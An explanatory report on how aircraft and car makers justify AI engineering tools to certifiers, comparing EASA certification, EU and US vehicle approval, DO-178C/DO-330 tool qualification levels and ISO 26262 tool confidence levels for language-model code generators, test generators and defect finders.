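# How aerospace and automotive firms justify AI engineering tools to certifiers

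## What certifiers approve and where AI tools enter engineering

AI engineering tools are programs built with machine learning that help engineers design a product or gather evidence about its safety. Aircraft makers use them to predict loads, airflow and fatigue life. Car makers use them to write code and tests and to generate virtual test drives. Makers in both industries are responsible for safety under public law, and when their evidence of safety comes partly from a learned model, someone has to show why the model can be trusted. The certifier decides whether to accept that justification. For aircraft, the certifier is an aviation authority, and for vehicles it is an approval authority or the technical service that tests on its behalf. Certifiers approve the product, and they consider a tool to the extent that the case for the product relies on it.

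### How an aircraft type gets its certificate

A type certificate is an authority's confirmation that an aircraft design meets safety and environmental rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued these certificates in the European Union since 2003, and its *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps. First, the manufacturer, as applicant, presents its design, and the requirements in force at that date become the certification basis. Second, the applicant proposes a certification programme that names a means of compliance for each requirement. This is the agreed way of showing that the design meets the requirement, such as test, analysis or inspection. Carrying out the programme is the third step and the longest. Fourth, if the results convince EASA, it closes the investigation and issues the certificate.

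This process usually takes five to seven years for a large airliner, according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. Even a derivative of an existing aircraft requires extensive documentation. When Airbus built a new fuel tank into the fuselage of its A321XLR, the existing specifications for large aeroplanes did not fully cover the design, so EASA wrote special conditions on crash safety, fire and occupant protection. Before approval, Airbus and EASA held over 400 technical meetings, three test aircraft flew 900 hours, and more than 500 certification documents were reviewed and signed.

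EASA sorts the means of compliance under ten codes. EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, the part of the design rules on type certificates, lists calculation and analysis (MC2) under engineering evaluations and groups simulation (MC8) with laboratory, ground and flight tests. An applicant that relies on calculation should name each software tool and its version, state the method, assumptions, limitations and intended use, and address the tool's verification and validation. Verification shows that the computer solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation shows how closely the result matches the real world for the intended use. EASA wrote this guidance with ordinary software in mind, but it does not exempt neural networks.

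The applicant for a large aircraft must also hold a design organisation approval, which means that EASA has accepted its people, procedures and lines of responsibility. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, which contains the rules for these approvals, the organisation must keep an independent verification function that checks its showings of compliance. The first people an AI tool's output has to satisfy therefore usually work for the applicant. The organisation itself then declares that it has demonstrated compliance and has identified no feature that may make the aircraft unsafe.

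EASA does not check all of an applicant's evidence. The applicant divides its programme into groups of related evidence, called compliance demonstration items, and EASA assesses how likely each item is to contain an undetected breach of the rules and how much harm that breach could do. The method, set out in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, takes account of the organisation's record and of whether the item is novel or complex. A technique can be novel for one applicant even if a competitor uses it routinely. EASA's examples of novelty include a change of software tool and the replacement of tests by simulation. An item is critical if, for instance, a failure there could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition of the aircraft. EASA uses these assessments to place each item in one of four risk classes. In Class 1, it leaves the evidence to the applicant. In Class 4,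 its experts typically read a large amount of data, examine how test results are interpreted and attend many of the tests. EASA keeps the right to examine any of the data in every class.

### Cars: approval before sale, or checks after it

European vehicle approval follows the same order as aviation approval. The maker presents a vehicle type, a technical service tests it or watches the maker's tests, and a national approval authority grants type approval before the first sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a maker that wants to use a mathematical model for approval must compare the model's results with those of a physical test, and the approval authority receives a validation report. The authority may ask for a new validation if the maker later changes the model or the software in a way likely to invalidate that report.

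Under self-certification in the United States, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve them beforehand. NHTSA (2020) explained in a December notice that the test procedures in the standards bind only the agency's own testing, so makers may use other methods. A maker may base its certification on simulations or engineering analyses if it has exercised reasonable care in concluding that the vehicle would pass NHTSA's test. The notice withdrew part of a 2016 letter to Google, in which the agency had said that nobody could validly certify a car that NHTSA was unable to test, such as one without a steering wheel.

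NHTSA enforces its standards after cars go on sale. According to *OVSC Mission*, the agency's description of its compliance office, last revised in 2013, the office buys new cars from dealers and sends them to contracted laboratories for testing. If a car appears to fail, the office opens an investigation, which can end in a recall. During the investigation, the maker may examine the test data and the failed vehicle. The American Automotive Policy Council, a trade body for US carmakers, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It adds that many makers find the American system more stringent, though the council has an obvious interest in saying so.

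The two systems differ mainly in when a carmaker must justify an AI tool. A European carmaker that puts a model's output into an approval file must defend that output before it sells a car. An American carmaker may never have to defend it to outsiders unless a car fails a test. Its evidence of reasonable care is then its records of why it trusted the tool, which it must have created before the failure.

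### Simulations, surrogate models and language models

Engineers relied on computer predictions long before machine learning. Finite-element simulation divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load while staying in balance with its neighbours. Engineers use the results to find stresses, or the load at which a panel buckles. Fluid simulation divides the air around a wing or a car into cells and solves the equations for how mass, momentum and energy move between them. Detailed runs can take hours or days on large computers, which limits how many designs and conditions a team can try.

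A surrogate model is a shortcut. The team runs the slow simulation for a sample of designs, then fits a fast model, often a neural network, to the results, and from then on asks the fast model. It answers in a fraction of a second, but it does not solve the equations. It has learned a pattern from examples, and for a design unlike any of them it may return a wrong number that looks as respectable as a right one. There are also two layers of error to account for. If *y* is the real strength of a panel, *f* the simulated strength and *g* the surrogate's prediction, then

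*g* − *y* = (*g* − *f*) + (*f* − *y*).

The first bracket is the surrogate's error relative to the simulation. The second is the simulation's error relative to the real world, which remains even if the surrogate matches the simulation exactly.

Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text, including program code. Engineers use them to draft requirements, write software and propose test cases. A colleague can read this output, and a computer can run the code. By contrast, checking a strength figure given on its own requires a second calculation or a physical test.

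### Three places for AI

AI can be part of the product, as in a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, and the model's mistakes then happen in flight. It can also be in a tool that makes the product, such as a language model that writes flight software or an optimiser that proposes the shape of a bracket. A mistake then becomes a flaw in the design, which later reviews and tests may still catch. Or it can be in a tool that produces evidence about the product, such as a surrogate model whose predictions go into a strength report. That tool does not add a flaw to the aircraft, but it can fail to reveal an existing one, perhaps at a stage when nobody will look again.

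Both industries grade how much care a developer must take with each on-board function. Aviation uses assurance levels for design and development, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Each step up requires more reviews, tests and records. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) under the standard ISO 26262, from A to D, the most demanding. Engineers assign a level by considering how severe an injury could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how well the driver could control the outcome. A function's level also influences the qualification level of a tool that helps to build or check it.

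ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, divides the field differently, into AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. The first two concern the product, and AI used in the design office falls into the third. The report's example grading, which runs from A1 to D, has two levels for AI used only during development: B1 where the function under development could make automated decisions, and B2 where it could not.

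That line depends on what the finished function does, so a tool that writes code and a tool that tests it can land on the same level. This is too coarse for deciding what proof each tool needs, because the test might have caught an error in the code. ISO and IEC were also addressing electrical and electronic safety systems, so a wing panel falls outside their subject. Their three uses are still a helpful reference because they confirm that AI can affect safety even when it runs only on an engineer's computer.

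### One network from sketch to compliance report

Aircraft makers build wings and fuselages from stiffened panels, which are thin sheets with ribs. Airbus has studied a tool for predicting the strength of such panels. Suppose a neural network uses a panel's dimensions, material and loads to predict the load at which the panel fails, but sometimes overstates its strength by 10 per cent.

At the sketching stage, an engineer uses the network to rank several thousand layouts and keeps the best twenty. The network's error may put a poor layout on the list or keep a good one off it. A finite-element run then identifies the poor layout, and the company has lost some time and perhaps a small weight saving. The company sends none of the network's figures to EASA, so it doesn't have to justify the network to the agency.

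Later the team has to check the chosen panel against thousands of load cases, which are combinations of gusts, manoeuvres and landings. It uses the network to pick the 200 worst and runs the full simulation only on those. If the network overstates the panel's strength in a case and leaves it off the list, nobody will simulate that case. The network's output therefore has certification credit, which means it is accepted as evidence or as a reason to omit a check or a physical test. Here it is a reason to omit a check, and this reliance is easy to overlook because the compliance report contains only simulated figures.

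In the last version, the network's own prediction goes into the report. Suppose the network predicts that the panel can carry 108 per cent of the required load. If that prediction is 10 per cent too high, the true figure is 108/1.10, or about 98 per cent, and the panel is too weak. The applicant now has to give the full account EASA expects for a calculation tool, including the limits within which its predictions hold, and show that an 8 per cent margin covers the remaining error. If the team retrains the network halfway through the project, it has to identify and validate the new version, and possibly update the certification programme.

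EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, describes in general terms when a tool needs qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. By that test, the sketching use is harmless, but both later uses need either full, independent verification or a qualified tool.

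The network also changes how closely EASA looks. For a panel whose failure could be catastrophic, EASA's tables for likelihood and for risk combine like this:

| Record of the design organisation | Familiar method, not complex | New network, not complex | New network, complex analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| Low or unknown | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 4 |

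EASA's examples of complexity include an analysis that is sensitive to its assumptions and could leave a small margin of safety, so the panel at 108 per cent probably belongs in the right-hand column. For an experienced manufacturer, the item could then move from Class 1, where EASA would not have looked at it, to Class 3, where EASA reads much of the data. EASA can raise or lower these initial classes for recorded reasons. The class determines how much EASA examines, but the applicant has to prove compliance in every class.

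### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft and vehicles

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. It affects aircraft and vehicles indirectly. An annex lists existing product laws in two sections, and the high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, alongside the product law. Civil aviation and motor vehicles are in Section B, which includes the 2019 regulation on type-approval requirements for vehicle safety, according to the copy of *Annex I* at artificialintelligenceact.eu. Only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products. Their main effect is to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the aviation and vehicle laws. An aircraft maker therefore still deals with EASA,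 which proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the Act.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left this route in place and widened it slightly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now lets member states allow makers of Section B products to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions, on a plan agreed with the competent authority. Seven more articles of the aviation regulation now oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account, a change the legislators called a technical correction (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, so the indirect route has become more common.

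The revised definition of a "safety component" may matter more for engineering tools, because the duty in the aviation regulation concerns AI systems that are safety components. The term now covers a component of a product or AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control. A strength predictor used only in the design office is hard to describe as a component of the aircraft. But the legislators added that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, and a lawyer could argue that overstating a panel's strength is such a failure. The classification makes little practical difference to an applicant who wants to use the prediction in a compliance report, since the aviation rules already require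 a validated tool.

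## When an engineering tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is evidence that engineers can rely on a software tool where nobody otherwise checks its output. Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how a team uses it. An engineer who reviews and tests a function drafted by a language model, as she would a colleague's work, does not have to qualify the model. But if she skips the review because the model rarely makes mistakes, someone has to show that the model is good enough to replace the review.

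In aviation, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the software standard requires and nobody verifies its output, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). That paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish the standards. The tool must then provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, under a passage of the software standard reproduced in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, by the tool vendor LDRA.

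In aviation, qualification applies to one tool on one airborne system. A supplier can sell a package of evidence with its tool, but each user still has to show that the package suits the project. In IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, "qualification" describes a level of quality that a tool reaches before anyone uses it. A supplier who advertises a "qualified" tool may therefore not mean qualified in the aviation sense.

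### The aviation scheme: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C covers the development of airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools. Both are an acceptable means of compliance under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant may propose another method to EASA, but the method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

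A tool needs qualification if the applicant will use it to satisfy an objective of DO-178C, such as source code that conforms to the coding standard, and nobody will independently verify its output. Verifying the output of a tool that writes code means reviewing or testing the code. If the tool detects errors, somebody has to confirm the activity that it replaced, which usually means repeating the search, because a report of "no defects" looks the same whether the code is clean or the tool missed something. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, normally need no qualification because later testing of the software verifies their output.

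Where nobody verifies the output, DO-178C has three criteria for classifying the use:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team also uses its result to drop or reduce some other step.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team claims credit only for the item that the tool checked or produced.

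The certification consultant Frédéric Pothon gives two examples of criterion 3: a program that checks source code against a coding standard, and one that turns test cases into test procedures. DO-178C relies on several successive checks, which *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) compares to filters. A criterion 2 use removes one of these checks. Suppose an analyser searches source code for arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the computer to store. If the team uses the analyser in place of that part of the code review, criterion 3 applies. If the team also cuts the tests that would have provoked an overflow, criterion 2 applies instead.

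The criterion and the level of the airborne software together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). EASA's guidance links them as follows:

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and the team drops another step | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (failure could be catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
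| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Most tools are at TQL-5, where DO-330 has 14 objectives. The user needs no documents from the tool's developer and can treat the tool as a black box. She writes down what the project needs from the tool, installs it where it will run and tests it against those needs. She also checks that these needs cover all the certification credit she intends to claim, records and archives the tool's version, and analyses its known problems.

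At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe every function it has, including functions the project will never use, and someone must verify that the tool meets those requirements. The developer must also provide details of the tool's architecture. If a supplier cannot provide all this, the user may supplement the data. A user with a criterion 2 tool may instead give up the extra credit and qualify the tool at TQL-5.

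From TQL-3 to TQL-1, the developer's work becomes more like developing flight software. The developer verifies the tool's specification, design, code and integration, and measures how much of its requirements and code the tests cover. At TQL-2 and TQL-1, reviewers also check that the architecture correctly identifies outside components, such as the routines that manage files and memory. TQL-1, which has 76 objectives, also requires tests of every function the tool uses from those components. Pothon regards code generators and similar tools that produce configuration files as perhaps the only real examples of criterion 1, and he considers the effort of qualifying one comparable to that for the flight software itself.

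### The car scheme: ISO 26262

Carmakers follow clause 11 of ISO 26262, part 8. *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, by itemis, explains that the clause does not require every tool to be qualified. The user makes two judgements about each use of a tool and combines them into a tool confidence level (TCL).

One judgement, tool impact, is whether a malfunction in a given use of the tool could introduce a safety-relevant error or leave one undetected. The use is rated TI2 if it could and TI1 if not. Most tools are TI2, according to OneSpin's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*.

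The user also estimates error detection, which is how likely the surrounding process is to prevent or catch a malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* defines TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium confidence and TD3 as everything else. A TI1 use always has confidence level TCL1. For a TI2 use, TD1 leads to TCL1, TD2 to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3.

A tool needs qualification at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1. This numbering is the reverse of DO-330's, where TQL-1 is the most demanding level. The user determines the level for a particular use in a particular set of tools. The user also records the tool's configuration, the computer environment and the highest ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) involved (Bagnara, *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*).

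ISO 26262 has four qualification methods. The user can draw on records of successful earlier use, evaluate the supplier's development process, validate the tool by testing it against its requirements, or use a tool developed under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool, the standard highly recommends the first two methods at ASIL A and B, and the last two at ASIL C and D. For a TCL2 tool, it highly recommends the first two through ASIL C and the last two only at ASIL D.

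Most tools have impact TI2, so the result depends mainly on the detection grade, which has no numerical threshold. Some suppliers publish a classification of their own products. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, for instance, is based on an analysis of how the company's testing tool could fail and what the effects would be. A supplier can analyse its tool's malfunctions well, but it does not know which reviews and tests a customer will skip.

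### A code generator, a test generator and a defect finder

The following classification applies the criteria to different uses of three AI tools on a demanding project, either level A software for an aircraft or ASIL D software for a car. One language model writes source code from a detailed design, another writes test procedures, and a neural network trained on known bugs flags defects in source code. The levels for cars are estimates because they depend on the rest of the carmaker's process.

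| Tool and use | Aircraft, level A | Car, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator; engineers review and test all the code | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
| Code generator; nobody compares the code with the design | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on later tests |
| Test generator; engineers review every test | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
| Test generator; no review | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | Usually TCL3 |
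| Defect finder; engineers still do the full review | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
| Defect finder in place of part of the review | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Defect finder in place of part of the review and some tests | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | Usually TCL3 |

The aviation and automotive schemes agree when people check all of a tool's output, and disagree most about tools that can miss errors. In aviation, an unreviewed code generator has to meet 76 objectives and an unreviewed test generator 14. The lighter treatment of test generators makes sense if missed errors are rare, since someone must first have made the error and other checks may still catch it. ISO 26262 puts tools that can insert an error and tools that can miss one in the same impact class, TI2, so the two generators can end up at the same confidence level. Aviation's lighter treatment is harder to defend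 when language models generate both the code and the tests, because the code may then contain more errors, possibly of a kind that the test generator tends to miss.

The two industries also consider risk at different points. In aviation, the software level helps determine the TQL, while in the car scheme the ASIL affects only the choice of qualification method, not the confidence level. A carmaker can also claim medium confidence in its later checks, but DO-178C has no equivalent option when an applicant decides whether a tool needs qualification. An appendix to DO-330 discusses lowering a TQL when other activities would probably have caught the same errors, but the applicant has to coordinate this closely with the authority.

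ISO 26262 includes a tool's track record among its standard qualification methods, whereas DO-330 treats it as an alternative method. Pothon describes how an applicant could first qualify a checker at TQL-5 and keep records of its use. If the records show that another verification step never found an error, the applicant may propose to drop that step and qualify the checker at TQL-4.

A team can also leave its code generator unqualified and check the generated code with a qualified tool. According to DO-330's appendix, the checking tool must then cover every objective that applies to the code and run in a suitable configuration. The generator must not be able to interfere with the checking tool, and a single fault, for example in a shared library, must not affect both. DO-330 also raises the possibility of using two different unqualified tools, but Pothon notes that the standard does not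 define how much credit this earns, so authorities may give different answers. The next section discusses whether two AI tools can check each other.

### EASA's filter for all safety-related activities

EASA's September 2026 conference paper extends aviation's trigger for tool qualification beyond software. It calls for a tool to be qualified in proportion to the risk whenever a safety-related activity relies on its output without full, independent verification. EASA describes this as a filter for AI tools in approved organisations and wants it to be specific to each domain, so the filter for airborne software could differ from the one for maintenance. The paper is a position statement for an international meeting and does not list qualification levels or objectives.

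Reviewing a sample of a tool's output does not meet the demand for full verification. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 test procedures, 10 of them are faulty, and engineers review a random sample of 50. The sample will contain none of the faulty procedures about 60 per cent of the time. The review helps to estimate the tool's error rate, and that estimate could be part of a qualification, but the team is still relying on the tool for the 950 procedures it did not verify.

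EASA's demand for proportionality may also be stricter than DO-178C in one case. Under DO-178C, a criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5 at every software level, even if an error it misses could be catastrophic. An authority that applies the 2026 paper literally could expect more evidence for a learned defect finder used on level A software than for one used on level D software.

### Why a structural solver is outside DO-330

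DO-330 normally does not apply to a finite-element solver, even though a solver that overstates the strength of a panel can lead to an unsafe aircraft. DO-330 is independent of any domain, so another standard has to invoke it, define when a tool needs qualification and assign the qualification levels. DO-178C does this for airborne software, and its sister standard DO-278A does it for air traffic systems. EASA's guidance on DO-178C and DO-330 covers software installed on aircraft, engines and propellers. A solver runs in the design office and replaces no step in the development of that software.

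A solver that met all 76 objectives at TQL-1 could still give the wrong strength if an engineer chose the wrong material data or an unsuitable model of a joint. Tool qualification shows that a program meets its requirements, but the certifier also needs to know how closely the calculated strength matches that of a real panel. EASA therefore judges solvers, and surrogate models of panel strength, by its rules for calculation and simulation.

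An engineering tool can need qualification when its output goes into the aircraft. For example, a neural network might calculate a table of load limits and write it directly to a data file for the flight-control computer. DO-178C treats such files as parameter data, and a tool that generates them falls under criterion 1 if its output isn't verified. EASA's filter also covers the previous section's network, which selects load cases for full simulation, because leaving out a critical case resembles missing a defect.

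### Output that varies

DO-330 was written with conventional programs in mind. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) includes the means of ensuring a TQL-5 tool's determinism in the information for the authority. A deterministic program always generates the same output from the same input. As leocamello points out in *DO-178C Traceability*, a language model may write different code on two runs of the same prompt.

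Variation between runs does little harm if engineers verify every output, because they check the actual code that goes into the aircraft. It is a serious problem if nobody reviews a code generator's output, because a function that passed the qualification tests may come out differently on the next run. A defect finder may miss a defect on some runs. If it flags a certain defect in 95 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, three runs would all miss the defect only about once in 8,000 times. But the runs are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has never learned to recognise a type of defect will probably miss it every time.

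Users can remove the variation. The aviation news outlet The Air Current notes that a "frozen" model, which no longer learns, may be deterministic on suitable hardware. With a language model, the user also has to hold constant the random choices involved in generating text. The tool then gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it receives the same input. A small change in the wording of the design may still produce quite different code, so repeatability removes only part of the difficulty.

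### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers of language models replace them often, and a qualification covers a particular version. DO-330 lets a project reuse a qualified tool without further work if the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same and the required qualification level is no higher. If only the environment changes, such as when the company buys new workstations, the user can assess the change without the developer. If the tool itself changes, someone has to analyse the impact and repeat the affected verification. EASA's guidance on changes to airborne software also lists new tool versions among the items to analyse.

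The developer of a conventional tool can usually identify which functions a new release changes, and the user focuses on retesting those. Retraining a neural network can change millions of its parameters, and nobody can be certain that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same, so the cautious course is to repeat all the qualification tests.

A new version of a tool may score better overall and still miss defects that the old version caught. Suppose a defect finder caught 396 of 400 planted defects, and its successor catches 397. If the old version caught two of the three defects that the new one misses, a project that had cut its tests for that type of defect would be worse off after the update. The user should compare the versions defect by defect and reconsider every check that the project dropped because of the old results.

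Hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, also make record-keeping harder. Even TQL-5 requires the user to identify and archive the tool's configuration, but the user has no copy of a hosted model, and the supplier may change the model without changing its name or withdraw a version. The manufacturer may then be unable to reproduce the evidence if an authority has questions about it after an accident.

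A manufacturer can keep a model from changing by running a fixed copy on its own computers, but it then misses later improvements. If it uses a hosted model instead, it needs at least a named version and a contractual promise of notice before any change. Updates also weaken an argument based on past use, because a thousand successful reviews by one version are only indirect evidence about the next. An applicant who expects frequent updates may find it cheaper to verify every output than to requalify the tool each time.

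### No specification to test against

Qualification tests compare a tool with its requirements. The requirements for a conventional code generator contain all the rules for translating a design diagram into code. Reviewers check the rules, and tests confirm that the tool follows them. A language model has no such rules because it learned from examples. EASA's conference paper acknowledges that, for learned systems in general, engineers may not be able to describe behaviour fully by breaking system requirements down into requirements for each part.

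DO-178C leaves more room for AI that checks flight software than for AI that writes it without review. A code generator whose output nobody reviews needs at least TQL-4, even for level D software. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the requirements have to cover every function of the tool, and it is hard to see how anyone could write them for a general-purpose language model. At TQL-5, the user only has to state what the project needs from the tool, for example that it flags every division by zero. The user can at least write such a requirement for a learned defect finder.

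Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 is harder still because, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software confirms, the programs used to build or test it also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. A program that could insert an error into the tool has to reach the same level as the tool. Training software produces the values that determine what a neural network does, so on a plain reading it would have to reach the network's level.

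TQL-5 may not be enough for a learned defect finder. A conventional checker applies the same rule to every line, so a few well-chosen tests per rule are informative. A neural network may find a division by zero in ordinary code but miss one in code written in an unusual style. The 14 objectives may still be adequate, but the standards give an applicant little help in arguing that they are. In *Explicate ’78*, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, the model for DO-330. They observed that the reasoning connecting DO-178C's evidence to its conclusions is difficult to discern.

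DO-330's treatment of emulators may be a better precedent. An emulator imitates the flight computer so that engineers can test software without the real hardware. To qualify one for tests that would normally need the real computer, an applicant can run a representative set of tests on both and compare the results. The applicant gets credit only for tests on which the two are equivalent. Similarly, an applicant could compare a defect finder with expert reviewers on representative code and claim credit only for the defect types and coding styles in the comparison. The applicant would then have to justify the choice of code, which is a question about data rather than software development.

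ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, lists desirable properties of data, such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Validas, a company that works on tool qualification, suggests in *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* deriving a class of potential tool errors from each property. For example, an analyst would consider how a labelling tool could make a data set incomplete and which later step would reveal the gap.

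### Drafts that may fill the gap

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It would build on their 2024 report on AI and functional safety. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance covers AI that helps to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. The scope of the 2024 report mentioned only design and development, so adding verification brings in test generators and defect finders explicitly. The draft also has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC records show that the examples part reached committee draft and that comments closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so manufacturers cannot yet treat the appendix as an agreed method.

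EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Its consultation page still describes the document as a proposed issue (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), it also leaves some room for off-the-shelf language models but strictly limits how critical their use may be. The concept paper is not binding. EASA set out its filter for tools in the conference paper three months later.

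The concept paper and the filter don't specify which techniques a developer should use. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) found no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives for AI systems. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE planned to publish a joint standard on AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026. For now, an applicant who wants credit for unverified AI output in software development has to apply DO-330 as it stands or agree on an alternative with the authority.

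## Whether independent checking can replace trust in AI-written code and tests

A manufacturer that wants a language model to draft flight or vehicle software can hardly qualify the model under DO-330, so it usually argues that it doesn't have to. The argument goes as follows:

1. Code, tests and requirements drafted by a model are ordinary engineering artefacts.
2. The normal process checks every such artefact.
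3. Those checks catch the errors that matter.
4. Nobody therefore relies on the model itself, and it needs no qualification.

EASA's filter for AI tools leaves room for checking to replace trust in the tool if the checking is full and independent. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) applies this reasoning to DO-178C, writing for Astra Labs, which develops AI software for this kind of work. He adds that the firm must record which artefacts came from a model and whether an engineer has reviewed them. Otherwise the model would need a qualification level, which Seres considers infeasible for language models at present. The toolmaker Vector sells a test generator based on the same idea. Its language model finds the functions that implement a requirement and writes tests for them, and an engineer reviews both.

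The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premises are easiest to defend when each check compares the model's output with something from another source, such as a physical measurement or a requirement that an engineer wrote. They are much harder to defend when one model writes both the code and the expected test results.

### The same rules, but different errors

According to Parasoft, another toolmaker, the MISRA consortium, whose coding rules are common in embedded software, holds AI-written code to the same standards as human-written code. Engineers must review it, unit-test it and analyse it with static tools, which examine code without running it. But MISRA relaxes its advisory rules somewhat for code from conventional generators.

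Conventional generators also have the practical advantage of translating an executable model, a diagram of the control system that engineers can run. As MISRA (2025) explains, ISO 26262 then requires back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the same test cases on the diagram and the code and compare the results. If a language model works from prose, engineers have no second set of results to compare with the code's, so somebody has to work out the right answer for every test.

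AI-written code can also do well on a check without being safer. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) gave language models the requirements and surrounding interfaces for 822 C and C++ functions and had them write the code. The car supplier AUMOVIO already had production code for these functions. A simple checker then counted violations of patterns inspired by automotive coding standards. In C, the best setup, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, averaged 1.22 violations per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' code.

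The difference came largely from defensive coding habits. The checker gives higher scores to functions that confirm a pointer is valid before using it. AUMOVIO's engineers often omit this check because another part of the program already guarantees the pointer is valid, while the models add it everywhere. The extra branches take up memory and complicate timing analysis. In C++, where the rules put more weight on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had 0.84 coding violations per function and the best model's had 1.25. The study did not measure whether the functions compiled, passed unit tests or met their requirements, so a function with a perfect score could still behave incorrectly.

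Violations of coding rules are probably becoming less of a problem. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (Umer, 2025) tested the models of early 2025 against MISRA C++, and according to Zinovyeva and colleagues, none produced compliant code by default. Newer models write much better code, and a firm can put its rules in the prompt, as AUMOVIO did. A misread requirement is more dangerous because the resulting code can still follow every coding rule.

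### Whether the requirements are good enough to check against

A reviewer can check code only against its documentation. AUMOVIO's data set excluded functions whose documentation was too incomplete to specify their behaviour, so the experiment covered the better-documented part of the company's code. When documentation is incomplete, a model has to guess the missing behaviour, and a reviewer may have no basis for rejecting the guess.

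One remedy is to write requirements in a controlled language, which has a fixed grammar and leaves less room for interpretation. Slides published by ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, describe an experiment in which models including GPT-5 turned requirements into test cases. The models usually succeeded with requirements in a controlled language, but invented details when they worked from free text. The engineer still has to get the content right. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, a 2026 study of generated tests, also found that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

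Errors in a hazard analysis do more damage because the analysis determines how strict the later checks are. Under ISO 26262, engineers use it to assign an ASIL to each hazardous event. Events below ASIL A are labeled QM (quality management), and the standard requires no special safety measures for them. If a model wrongly assigns QM to a dangerous event, the process will require fewer checks on the software that could cause it.

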